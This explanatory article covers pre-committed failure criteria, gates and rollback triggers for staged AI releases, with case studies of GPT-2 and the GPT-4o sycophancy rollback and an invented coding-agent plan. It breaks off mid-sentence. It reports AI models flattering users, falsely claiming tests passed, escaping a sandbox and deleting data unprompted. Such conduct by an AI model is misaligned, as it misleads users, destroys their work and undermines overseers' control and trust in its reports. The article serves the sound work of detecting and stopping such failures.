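# Pre-committed failure criteria and rollback triggers for staged releases of AI systems

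## Staged releases and why failure conditions are written first

A staged release opens an AI system to more users, or gives it wider permissions, in planned stages. The release plan sets the users, permissions and minimum length of each stage. Developers release the system slowly so that they can find its faults while few people rely on it and it can do little damage. They use the time between stages to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. There is no standard timetable. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

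A staged release protects people only if the developer is prepared to stop it. A developer who sees the results before deciding what would justify stopping is likely to find reasons to continue, so the developer should write down the stopping conditions before the first stage begins.

### The usual steps

Most staged releases start with research use. The people who built the system test it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts the files, tools and networks the system can reach, and nobody depends on the output yet. The developer's own staff then use the system for practical work, including tasks that nobody designed as tests, and it often gains access to the company's code and messages. The next stage is limited outside access for selected customers, researchers or people from a waiting list. General access then opens the system to anyone who accepts the terms, including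 people who want to do harm with it.

The choice of early outside users affects what a developer can learn. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board make that choice, since a staged release may not reveal every use of a model and a wider mix of early users would uncover more of them. The board would also help auditors, who might otherwise fear losing their access if they shared unflattering outputs.

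An invented example shows how a plan might look. Suppose that a software company has built a coding agent, an AI system that reads a programmer's code, edits it and runs commands. The invented company plans four stages:

| Stage of the invented release | Users | Permissions | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research use | 20 researchers | Sandbox only, no internet | 3 weeks |
| Staff use | 300 of the company's programmers | The company's own code | 4 weeks |
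| Limited outside access | 2,000 programmers who applied | The user's code; the user approves each command | 6 weeks |
| General access | Anyone with an account | The user's code; the agent runs commands without asking | No end date |

### Basic terms

Six terms recur in any plan of this sort.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The evidence required before the next stage may begin | A learner must pass a road test before driving alone |
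| Failure criterion | A statement, written before release, of what observation will count as failure | Parents write down that a temperature above 39 °C means the child is ill |
| Trigger | A failure criterion tied to a required action, a deadline and a named person or automatic system | Above 39 °C, the babysitter phones the doctor within ten minutes |
| Rollback | Returning users to an earlier version or an earlier, narrower stage | A café brings back last month's menu after complaints about the new one |
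| Exposure | The number of sessions, users or hours in which a failure could have occurred | The miles a new car has covered since it left the factory |
| Monitor | A person or program that watches for failures while the system is in use | A smoke alarm |

A gate keeps a release from moving forward without evidence, while a trigger stops or reverses a stage that has already begun. In the invented release, the gate before outside access might require four weeks of staff use with every flagged session reviewed. A failure criterion might be that the agent changes a file outside the project the user opened. That criterion becomes a trigger once the plan requires the engineer on call to suspend outside access within 30 minutes of seeing such a change.

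A clean record is stronger evidence when it covers more sessions. If each of the 20 researchers in the invented company runs five sessions a day for 15 working days, the research stage yields 1,500 sessions, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would probably never appear. At the same daily rate, the 300 staff programmers run 30,000 sessions over 20 working days. The same failure would then occur about three times, though whether anyone noticed would depend on the monitor.

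### Reversible and irreversible releases

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can put the old version back, as OpenAI did after its GPT-4o update of April 2025. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, anyone who downloads them can run, alter and share the model without the developer's help, and a rollback does not change those copies.

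A developer can also lose control of this choice. In 2022 Stability AI gave the public hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, so the company could no longer reverse the release by ending hosted access. Limited access carries the same risk on a smaller scale. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) noted a trade-off between the number of partners who receive a model and the likelihood that hacks or leaks will release it early.

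A developer can withdraw access to a hosted model but often cannot undo the effects of releasing it. Users keep the text and code they copied, and a competitor may have trained its own model on the outputs. If the invented coding agent deletes a customer's files, restoring last week's version of the agent does not restore the files. When a step cannot be reversed at all, a trigger that fires afterwards can only limit further damage, so nearly all the protection has to come from the gate before that step.

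### Origins, and the GPT-2 release

Software companies released products in stages long before AI developers did. In a canary release, engineers send a new version to a small share of users or servers, compare its errors with those of the old version, and then widen the release or withdraw it. The practice of writing down the conditions for stopping came from medicine. A clinical trial's protocol can contain stopping rules, set before the first patient enrols, that define which interim results would end the trial early, with statistical limits on how often chance alone would trigger them.

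The best-known early staged release in AI was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, as Solaiman and colleagues describe. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

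This differs from the usual sequence because OpenAI released increasingly capable models without expanding the audience, since every version was public from its first day. People could also download the models, so OpenAI could not undo a release and, at any point in 2019, could only withhold the next size.

OpenAI's posts on the release do not state in advance what would have stopped it. In the February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called its decision an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. An update in May listed factors behind the release of the second model, including how easily various users could generate coherent text with it, how soon others might replicate it, evidence of real-world use and the strength of demand for beneficial purposes. The list has no thresholds or weights, and OpenAI wrote that it remained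 uncertain about some of the factors.

The August post came closest to a stopping condition. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but thought it plausible that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, "could change this". The post gave two kinds of observation, more than the earlier posts had, but it did not specify how serious a finding would have to be, what OpenAI would then do, by when, or who would decide.

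Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism did produce a finding of the sort mentioned. They showed that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2, that is, train it further on chosen texts, to produce propaganda for four ideologies. In August OpenAI had also estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy, but by November its own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. OpenAI reported both results in the same November post that announced the full model's release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. Nobody can tell whether the Middlebury finding met the August condition, because OpenAI had not said which findings would count. It had not made detector accuracy a condition either.

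None of this makes the release a mistake. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model had less and less benefit. OpenAI monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but very few explicit plans, although Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. They also reported that it had been difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and called for better frameworks. Outsiders disagreed about the experiment. MIT Technology Review quoted Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, who thought it was useful, and Vanya Cohen, who had helped recreate GPT-2 and argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

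### The case for writing conditions first

Three pressures favour continuing a release once it has begun. The first is sunk cost. The team has spent months it cannot recover, and people commonly treat such an investment as a reason to continue. The second is commercial. After launch, customers have built the system into their work, and the company may have promised them the next stage. The third is that stopping immediately disrupts people who will complain, while its benefit is preventing a harm that might never have happened.

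Early data are ambiguous because they come from few sessions, and any single alarming event may have an innocent explanation. Someone who hopes to proceed can ask for one more week of data, and in any given week the request sounds reasonable. The GPT-2 release is a mild example of the problem. In August 2019 OpenAI cited a Cornell study in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*, and wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November Cornell's readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and the small size of the increase made OpenAI more inclined to release. Both interpretations are defensible. In August OpenAI considered how convincing the text was, and in November it considered how much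 the full model added. But a criterion written in February would have had to specify which comparison mattered before anyone knew whether it would favor release.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) makes the same argument more generally. It advises developers to tie their risk thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a system had crossed a threshold. Developers can then plan their response in advance and act at once, and outsiders can check whether they did. Frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on severe risks from their most capable models, are based on similar reasoning.

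One objection to writing failure criteria first is that teams know least about the system at that point. They may set a threshold so low that it halts a harmless release, or so high that it detects nothing and gives everyone false reassurance. The UK government allowed for this and expected developers to refine their thresholds periodically. That seems right, provided that developers make the revisions between stages and record their reasons. Raising a threshold on the day the system crosses it defeats the threshold's purpose. Even a poor threshold is more useful written down than kept as a private intention, because a colleague can point out what is wrong with it.

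A harder limit is that a written condition covers only what its writers thought of. The criterion about files in the invented coding agent's plan would not catch an agent that pastes a customer's password into a public bug report. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) provides a long catalogue of risks for use as a checklist, but warns readers not to treat it, or anything derived from it, as exhaustive. The UK government doubted that predefined tests could reliably detect even the risks developers had already identified, and suggested that developers also weigh unexpected observations and expert forecasts.

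OpenAI's testing methods show why the gap persists. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI accepts that it cannot test a model in every situation the model might meet. When it identifies a way in which a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tests for that failure and tracks the results across later models. These tests are good at showing whether a known fault has come back. But someone has to notice a fault before tests for it can be built, so a release plan made up only of such tests would not cover new faults.

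### OpenAI's three stages in November 2026

OpenAI now describes its gates much more explicitly than it did in 2019. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, which includes both limited and general access. It requires a safety review, a gate in the sense defined above, before the model advances. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after July 2026, when its models got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

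The safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet count on a model's alignment, the degree to which the model behaves as its developers intend. It considers training without live internet access the responsible approach, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes a gate within this stage. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that other safety-critical industries use, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration.

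In internal deployment, the model leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages and OpenAI's source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the scheme. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Before internal deployment, it tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before external deployment, it runs further evaluations, has outside parties test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. Evidence from one stage therefore informs the decision to proceed to the next, which is the main advantage of a staged release over a longer period of testing.

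The reviews have some effect on decisions. OpenAI reports that it has paused internal training, and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions show that the company is willing to stop, but a pause alone does not prove that anyone wrote down the reason for it beforehand.

The closest OpenAI comes to a full trigger is Control Room, a service that covers its research computing. Raj (2026) describes how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request, and Control Room denies the job any further model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests for output fail too. Control Room does not yet cover OpenAI's publicly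 served models, for which the company already had separate systems to take a deployment down.

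## How to write a failure condition

A service such as Control Room can stop a job quickly, but somebody has to decide beforehand which observations justify stopping it. Most plans start from a fear, such as an agent damaging a customer's work. To make the fear testable, a developer can identify the behaviour that would cause the harm and the record that behaviour would leave, then write a true-or-false statement about that record.

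The makers of the invented coding agent might fear that customers will ship broken software because they trusted the agent. This could happen if the agent tells a programmer that a test (a small program that checks whether other code works) passed when it failed or never ran. The agent's closing message and command log would contain evidence of this, so the company can define a failure as a closing message that claims a test passed when the log shows otherwise. Such false reports are a realistic worry. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not always honest about what it had done, as Pearl reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026).

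*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) similarly recommends translating requirements into measurable assertions. It advises developers to write assertions about an agent's whole sequence of steps, or about results over many runs, instead of a single output. An agent can delete a file and still produce correct code, and it may behave differently the next time it gets the same task.

Each step from a harm to the event that gets recorded makes the record a less exact measure of the harm. For example, broken software can reach customers without any false report, and a careful programmer may catch a false report before the software ships. The plan therefore usually needs several failure conditions for a serious harm, and it should state the harm beside each one so that colleagues can judge whether the condition still indicates that harm.

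### From "roll back if safety degrades" to a trigger

The hypothetical company has finished the research-use stage. It expands the rest of its plan and measures each stage in sessions, counting about five per user per day.

| Stage of the invented release | Users | Sessions a day | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | 400 of the company's programmers | 2,000 | The company's own code |
| Limited outside access | 4,000 programmers who applied | 20,000 | The user's code; the user approves each command |
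| Wider outside access | 40,000 people from a waiting list | 200,000 | The user's code; the user approves commands that delete data or use the internet |
| General access | Anyone with an account, about 400,000 people | 2,000,000 | The user's code; the agent runs commands without asking |

Suppose the first draft of the company's plan contains the line "roll back if safety degrades". Published advice can be nearly as vague. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt to 5–10 percent of traffic, watching it for 24–48 hours, and rolling back immediately if pass rates drop or user satisfaction declines. This specifies the share of traffic and the monitoring period, but not how large a drop should trigger a rollback. Even if the change had no effect, the measured pass rate would fall by chance about half the time.

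Two strangers applying the company's line would watch different things. One might count insulting answers and the other deleted files. A second draft, "roll back if the agent makes more false reports about tests", specifies the behaviour but doesn't define "more". Adding the definition based on the log helps, but the strangers could still disagree about the message "the tests should pass now", or about a test that passed before the agent's final edit and never ran again. The company decides that the message makes no claim about a result and that the second case is a failure. It then chooses which sessions its reviewers will read and how many failures are too many. The strangers would now agree on whether the agent had failed but not on what to do about it, so the final draft also specifies the response.

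| Part of the trigger | What the author must decide | Invented trigger for false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What counts as one failure | The closing message claims that a test passed, but the log has no successful run of that test after the last edit |
| Stage | Where the trigger applies | Limited outside access |
| Data | Which records to use, and who reads them | 500 random sessions a day; two reviewers judge each one separately, and a disagreement counts as a failure |
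| Period | How long to count | Any seven consecutive days, or 3,500 sessions |
| Threshold | How many failures are too many | 35, or 1 percent |
| Action | What to stop or reverse | Return outside users to the previous version |
| Deadline | How soon | Four hours after reviewers record the 35th failure |
| Who acts | Which person or automatic system | The engineer on call, or a named deputy after 15 minutes without an answer |
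| Re-entry condition | What evidence allows the stage to resume | A corrected version makes at most ten false reports in 3,500 staff sessions |

The company can check the wording by giving the same 30 session records, including some that are hard to classify, to two people who did not write the condition and asking each of them which records count as failures. If they disagree about a record, some word in the condition still needs a definition. The figure of 35 is a placeholder until the company has calculated how many failures would occur by chance.

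*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a similar list for agents that modify themselves. Each mandatory check needs an input, a definition of pass and fail, a version, an owner and an action on failure, and someone must have explicit authority to stop a limited release. The version is easy to forget. If the invented company changed its reviewers' instructions on the fourth day, it could no longer combine the failure counts from before and after the change.

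Data from an automated grader need particular care. Lonkar simulated a grader that overrated changes to an agent, in campaigns of ten changes each, about half of them harmful. When the bias was large enough to lift a harmful change above the pass mark, a gate that used the grader's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. A gate that first measured the grader's error against a reference procedure, and allowed for it, accepted none. The simulation involved no real agent and Lonkar chose the size of the bias, so the figures do not predict how often real graders fail. But the result was the same with 5,000 observations as with 80,000, which shows that a larger sample does not correct a grader's bias.

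*MMLA* (2026), a proposed design for systems that learn from their own memory, adds a rule that a stop condition is invalid if someone relaxes it after an unfavourable result without recording a new protocol.

A plan can also specify the action more exactly, because there are milder steps than a full rollback. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) distinguishes removing a new version immediately, restricting it to lower-risk environments, and demoting it to a sandbox or to shadow running, where it processes live requests without controlling anything. If a plan reads "restrict or roll back", whoever is on call has to choose between them.

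Re-entry conditions are often vague. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess model behaviour and validate safeguards. A condition worded this way describes the work to do before resuming, but outside readers could disagree about whether the results were good enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A numerical trigger can only cover behaviour that somebody measures. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

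OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before launch. It ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users. It ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Expert testers talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version to compare their reactions with those of other users.

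The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*) that these users were also more likely to return to it daily. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and a competitor, Anthropic, had developed such a test in 2022.

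Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had identified the specific concern but had no rule for weighing it against its numbers.

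OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and rolled the update out from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. It watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message, to reduce the damage quickly. It began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that all users had the older version by late Tuesday.

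OpenAI acted fairly quickly once the complaints arrived. Its larger mistake was the decision to launch, which OpenAI itself called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest miss was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. With a written criterion, OpenAI could have decided, before anyone saw the favourable numbers, what to do if they conflicted with the testers' impressions, though the criterion would not have made those impressions more precise.

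OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest one. The company did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A trigger should therefore specify which version to restore, and the developer should check that version against the same criterion.

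### Turning a tester's unease into a criterion

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination (false statements presented as fact), deception, reliability and personality as concerns that can block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Those signals would therefore prevail in a conflict like the one over GPT-4o, but the commitment does not specify how strong they must be. A company could technically keep it while deciding each time that the testers were not worried enough.

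Counting written objections would remove most of that discretion. The invented company could adopt the following gate before each stage:

> Eight testers each use the new version and the current version for ten hours, without knowing which is which. Before seeing any other results, each tester writes down whether they object to releasing either version and, if so, what behaviour they object to. If two or more object to the new version, the release manager postpones the stage. The stage may begin once the company has built a test for each behaviour described and the new version has passed every test.

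Objections can be counted objectively even though each one rests on a subjective judgement, and nobody has to prove that an objection is correct before it takes effect. Testers record their doubts before seeing the A/B results because they may dismiss a doubt after seeing strongly positive results. Their written descriptions give the engineers something to investigate.

The company might require two objections rather than one to avoid delaying too many harmless releases. Suppose each tester would object to a harmless version 5 percent of the time and to a seriously flawed one 40 percent of the time, independently of the others. Requiring two objections would delay about 6 percent of harmless releases and 89 percent of flawed ones. Requiring only one would delay 34 percent of harmless releases and 98 percent of flawed ones. These rates are invented, and testers who work together and share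 tastes are not independent, so a real panel would probably catch fewer flaws.

In the GPT-4o case, the users' preference was part of the problem, since people tend to like flattery. This weakens the objection that such a gate lets two people delay something that thousands of users prefer. A more practical worry is that managers may pick agreeable testers, or that testers will keep quiet once they see the consequences of a delay. The company can choose the panel before the new version exists and record how often its members object, since a panel that never objects is a weak safeguard.

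Developers can also replace a qualitative criterion with a measured one once they understand the behaviour. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process after the rollback. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and had reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80 percent.

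### Kinds of condition

A fixed limit is a number that does not depend on any other version, such as false reports in 1 percent of sessions. It suits a harm for which the developer can justify an acceptable level. It also needs a rule for near misses. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that passes a version if it meets every target, rejects it if any score falls below a critical line, and otherwise holds it for engineers to examine. For example, if the target is 90 points and the critical line is 70 percent of that, or 63 points, the gate holds a version that scores 80 and rejects one that scores 60. Holding a version is reasonable as long as users keep the old one in the meantime, which is also Lonkar's rule for inconclusive evidence.

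Developers should not copy fixed limits from one setting to another. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend setting hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, and considering usefulness only within those caps. They write that, as a rule of thumb, many teams tolerate catastrophic events in less than 0.1 percent of runs on high-risk test scenarios. The same limit would allow nearly 2,000 catastrophic events a day if applied to live sessions in the general access stage of the invented release.

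A limit relative to an earlier version suits behaviour for which nobody can defend an absolute limit, such as errors on deliberately difficult questions. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a prompt update that removed a reminder of a policy. The rate of policy violations in testing rose from 0.00 to 0.12, and the developers reverted the change. Averages can hide a decline, so *AgentDevel* (2026) counts the tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails. If an update fixes 40 tasks and breaks 40 others, the average stays the same, even though users may have relied on the 40 that broke.

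When a failure condition compares a release with an earlier version, the choice of version can decide whether the release passes. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the update had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but lower rates than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A rule against any increase in error rates would have blocked the update if the baseline was the 7 October version, but allowed it if the baseline was the August model. OpenAI had listed hallucination among its launch-blocking concerns in 2025, but without a stated limit and baseline, outsiders cannot tell whether this release was consistent with that commitment.

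Comparing each version only with its immediate predecessor also permits a slow decline. If every update may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can lose ten points without breaching the limit. Lonkar's remedy is a fixed reference version. Every update must score within a margin ε of the reference, and replacing the reference requires a separate test with its own tolerance ρ. After K replacements, the loss since the original reference is at most

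ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

provided that the tests are sound and the developer keeps measuring the same thing on the same kind of task. With ε at two points and three replacements at one point each, the total loss cannot exceed five points.

A developer should decide in advance which result will count if two sources of data disagree about the same comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, so it launched the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. Because the simulated conversations were deliberately adversarial, the online result may well be the better guide to ordinary use, but it is probably a weaker guide to dangerous conversations, which are rarer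 in ordinary traffic.

Some harms are so serious that one case should stop the release, without waiting for a seven-day average. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes two reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had irreversibly deleted data on its own initiative. OpenAI's documentation of the model describes a comparable case in which a user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines and the model could not find them. But a single-event trigger will fire more often as the release grows. An event that occurs once in a million sessions would happen about once every 500 days while only the invented company's staff use the model, and about twice a day under general access. The company has to define the event narrowly enough that it would stop two million sessions a day because of one case.

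A newly found capability can justify stopping a release before anyone has misused it. This kind of condition suits harms for which waiting for a first incident would be too late. In its August release, OpenAI continued to treat both updated models as High capability in biology and chemistry after each scored above indicative thresholds on three of four tests. At that level, a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. A written condition should state in advance on how many tests a model must score above the threshold, because people could disagree about how to treat a result of two out of four. The required response may be stronger safeguards instead of a rollback. A template policy from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, requires the developer to test more intensively and adopt matching safeguards if any listed condition fails. A 2025 edition of METR's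 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies and conditions for halting deployment plans in nine.

A safeguard can fail without any visible harm. If the developer opened a stage because a filter blocked malicious instructions, and the filter stops working, the evidence for opening the stage no longer applies. A trigger on the safeguard's performance gives an earlier warning than a trigger on harm, but the developer has to keep testing the safeguard after release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeats tests based on attacks that testers found earlier.

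Finally, every stage needs a condition for missing logs, because every other trigger depends on that data. If logging stopped at midnight, a day without recorded failures doesn't show that there were none. Qi and colleagues recommend making a minimum level of logging a condition of release, and *MMLA* includes missing records among its minimum reasons to stop. Logging often breaks for harmless reasons, so the action this condition triggers should be quick to reverse. An unexplained event that fits none of these conditions requires a catch-all trigger.

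### Five triggers for the invented coding agent

The trigger for false reports is a fixed limit. The invented company adds one trigger of each other kind, again with provisional figures.

| Kind of condition | Stages | Observation, data, period and threshold | Action and deadline | Who acts | Re-entry condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to an earlier version | All outside stages | Over any seven days, version-control logs show users undoing all the agent's edits in a share of sessions at least 2 percentage points higher than with the reference version, which 10 percent of users keep | Return all users to the reference version within four hours | Engineer on call | A corrected version stays within 1 point of the reference for seven days of staff use |
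| Single event | All | One report, from a user or a log, that the agent deleted data without permission and nobody can restore it, unless engineers disprove it within 30 minutes | Suspend the stage within one hour of the report | Engineer on call | Engineers find the cause, and a corrected version repeats the task 1,000 times in a sandbox without deleting data |
| New capability | All | In a monthly test, the agent exceeds its limits on three of four sets of tasks about attacking computer systems unaided | Admit no new users after 24 hours; return to staff use after seven days unless stronger safeguards are in place | Head of security | Outside testers find that the new safeguards meet a standard written before the test |
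| Failing safeguard | All outside stages | In a weekly exercise, the filter for malicious instructions hidden in files blocks fewer than 95 of 100 attacks | Turn off the agent's internet access within one hour | Security engineer on call | The filter blocks at least 98 of 100 new attacks |
| Loss of monitoring | All | In any 15 minutes, more than 1 percent of sessions have no complete command log | Refuse new sessions within five minutes | Automatic system | Logging works for one hour of test sessions, and reviewers have contacted the users whose logs are missing |

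The relative trigger requires some users to stay on the reference version because the kind of user changes from stage to stage. People from a waiting list may undo more edits than the company's own programmers, whichever version they have. Comparing their undo rate with last month's rate among staff would make this difference look like a fault in the new version.

The re-entry figures are stricter than the trigger thresholds when both use the same measure. Otherwise a version that had barely recovered could resume and set off the same trigger a day later. The filter also has to block new attacks, since engineers could fix it for the original 100 attacks and leave it weak against others.

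Two triggers may fire together. If the filter fails on the same day that users start undoing more edits, one trigger requires the company to switch off internet access and the other requires it to restore the reference version. The plan should state that both actions apply and that the stage resumes only when both re-entry conditions hold. Without that rule, a manager could resume the stage after meeting only the easier condition.

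## Setting thresholds, sample sizes and stage lengths

Most of the figures in the invented company's triggers are still guesses. To replace them, the company needs to know how often each trigger would fire by chance, how often it would miss a real problem, and how many clean sessions justify moving to the next stage. The methods for working these out come mainly from medicine and factory inspection, and they also work for AI releases, with some important exceptions.

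### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the agent never deletes anyone's data without permission during 14 days of staff use covering 28,000 sessions. By the rule of three, if no failure occurs in n sessions, the 95 percent upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n.

The derivation is short. If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

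(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n independent trials without a failure would occur less than 5 percent of the time. For 99 percent confidence, a company would replace the 3 with 4.6.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). No patient in any series had lost a limb or died because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending mainly on how many patients the surgeons had treated.

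For the coding agent, the bound is 3/28,000, or about 1 unauthorised deletion in 9,300 sessions. General access would bring 2,000,000 sessions a day. Even after two weeks of staff use without an unauthorised deletion, the agent could still delete customers' data up to about 214 times a day, or once every seven minutes.

A session counts towards n only if somebody would have noticed the failure had it occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the invented company relied on reviewers who read 500 of the 2,000 staff sessions each day, it would have 7,000 observations after two weeks. The bound would rise to about 1 in 2,300, or 857 deletions a day under general access. If an automatic monitor covered every session with 80 percent recall, the company would have the equivalent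 of 22,400 observations and a bound of 268 deletions a day, though recall is hard to estimate.

The plan's re-entry condition for unauthorised deletions is weak because, by the same rule, 1,000 clean sandbox runs only put an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the deletion rate, and only for the one task the corrected version repeats. Sandbox runs are inexpensive, so the company could require 30,000 and lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. The company would still know little about how the system behaves on similar tasks it had not tested.

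The bound is a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use 95 percent bounds to be conservative can go wrong when they use those bounds in later calculations. If the invented company planned its support staff around 214 deletions a day, it would probably hire too many people. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. For example, if the company watched for three kinds of severe failure and saw none, adding the three separate bounds would give 9/n. The bound for all three together is still 3/n, because no session had a failure of any of the three kinds.

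The alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. Even priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. From the same 28,000 clean sessions, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an average of about 71 deletions a day, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 36. *The Role of Informative Priors* therefore recommends using what is already known, which for the coding agent might be the record of earlier versions. This makes sense for budgeting but is less suitable for a gate, because a team that wants to launch could choose a favourable prior, whereas with 3/n it can choose only the confidence level.

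### How long each stage should last

Suppose the company will not open general access until it has evidence that unauthorised deletions happen in at most one in 1,000,000 sessions. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000,000 sessions without one. The time this takes depends on the stage.

| Stage of the invented release | Sessions a day | Days to reach 3,000,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | 2,000 | 1,500 |
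| Limited outside access | 20,000 | 150 |
| Wider outside access | 200,000 | 15 |
| General access | 2,000,000 | 1.5 |

Staff use alone would take more than four years. The company can move faster if each stage only has to justify the next one. A rate of 1 in 1,000,000 means two deletions a day under general access, so the company might apply the same limit of two a day to every stage. The length of a stage in days is then

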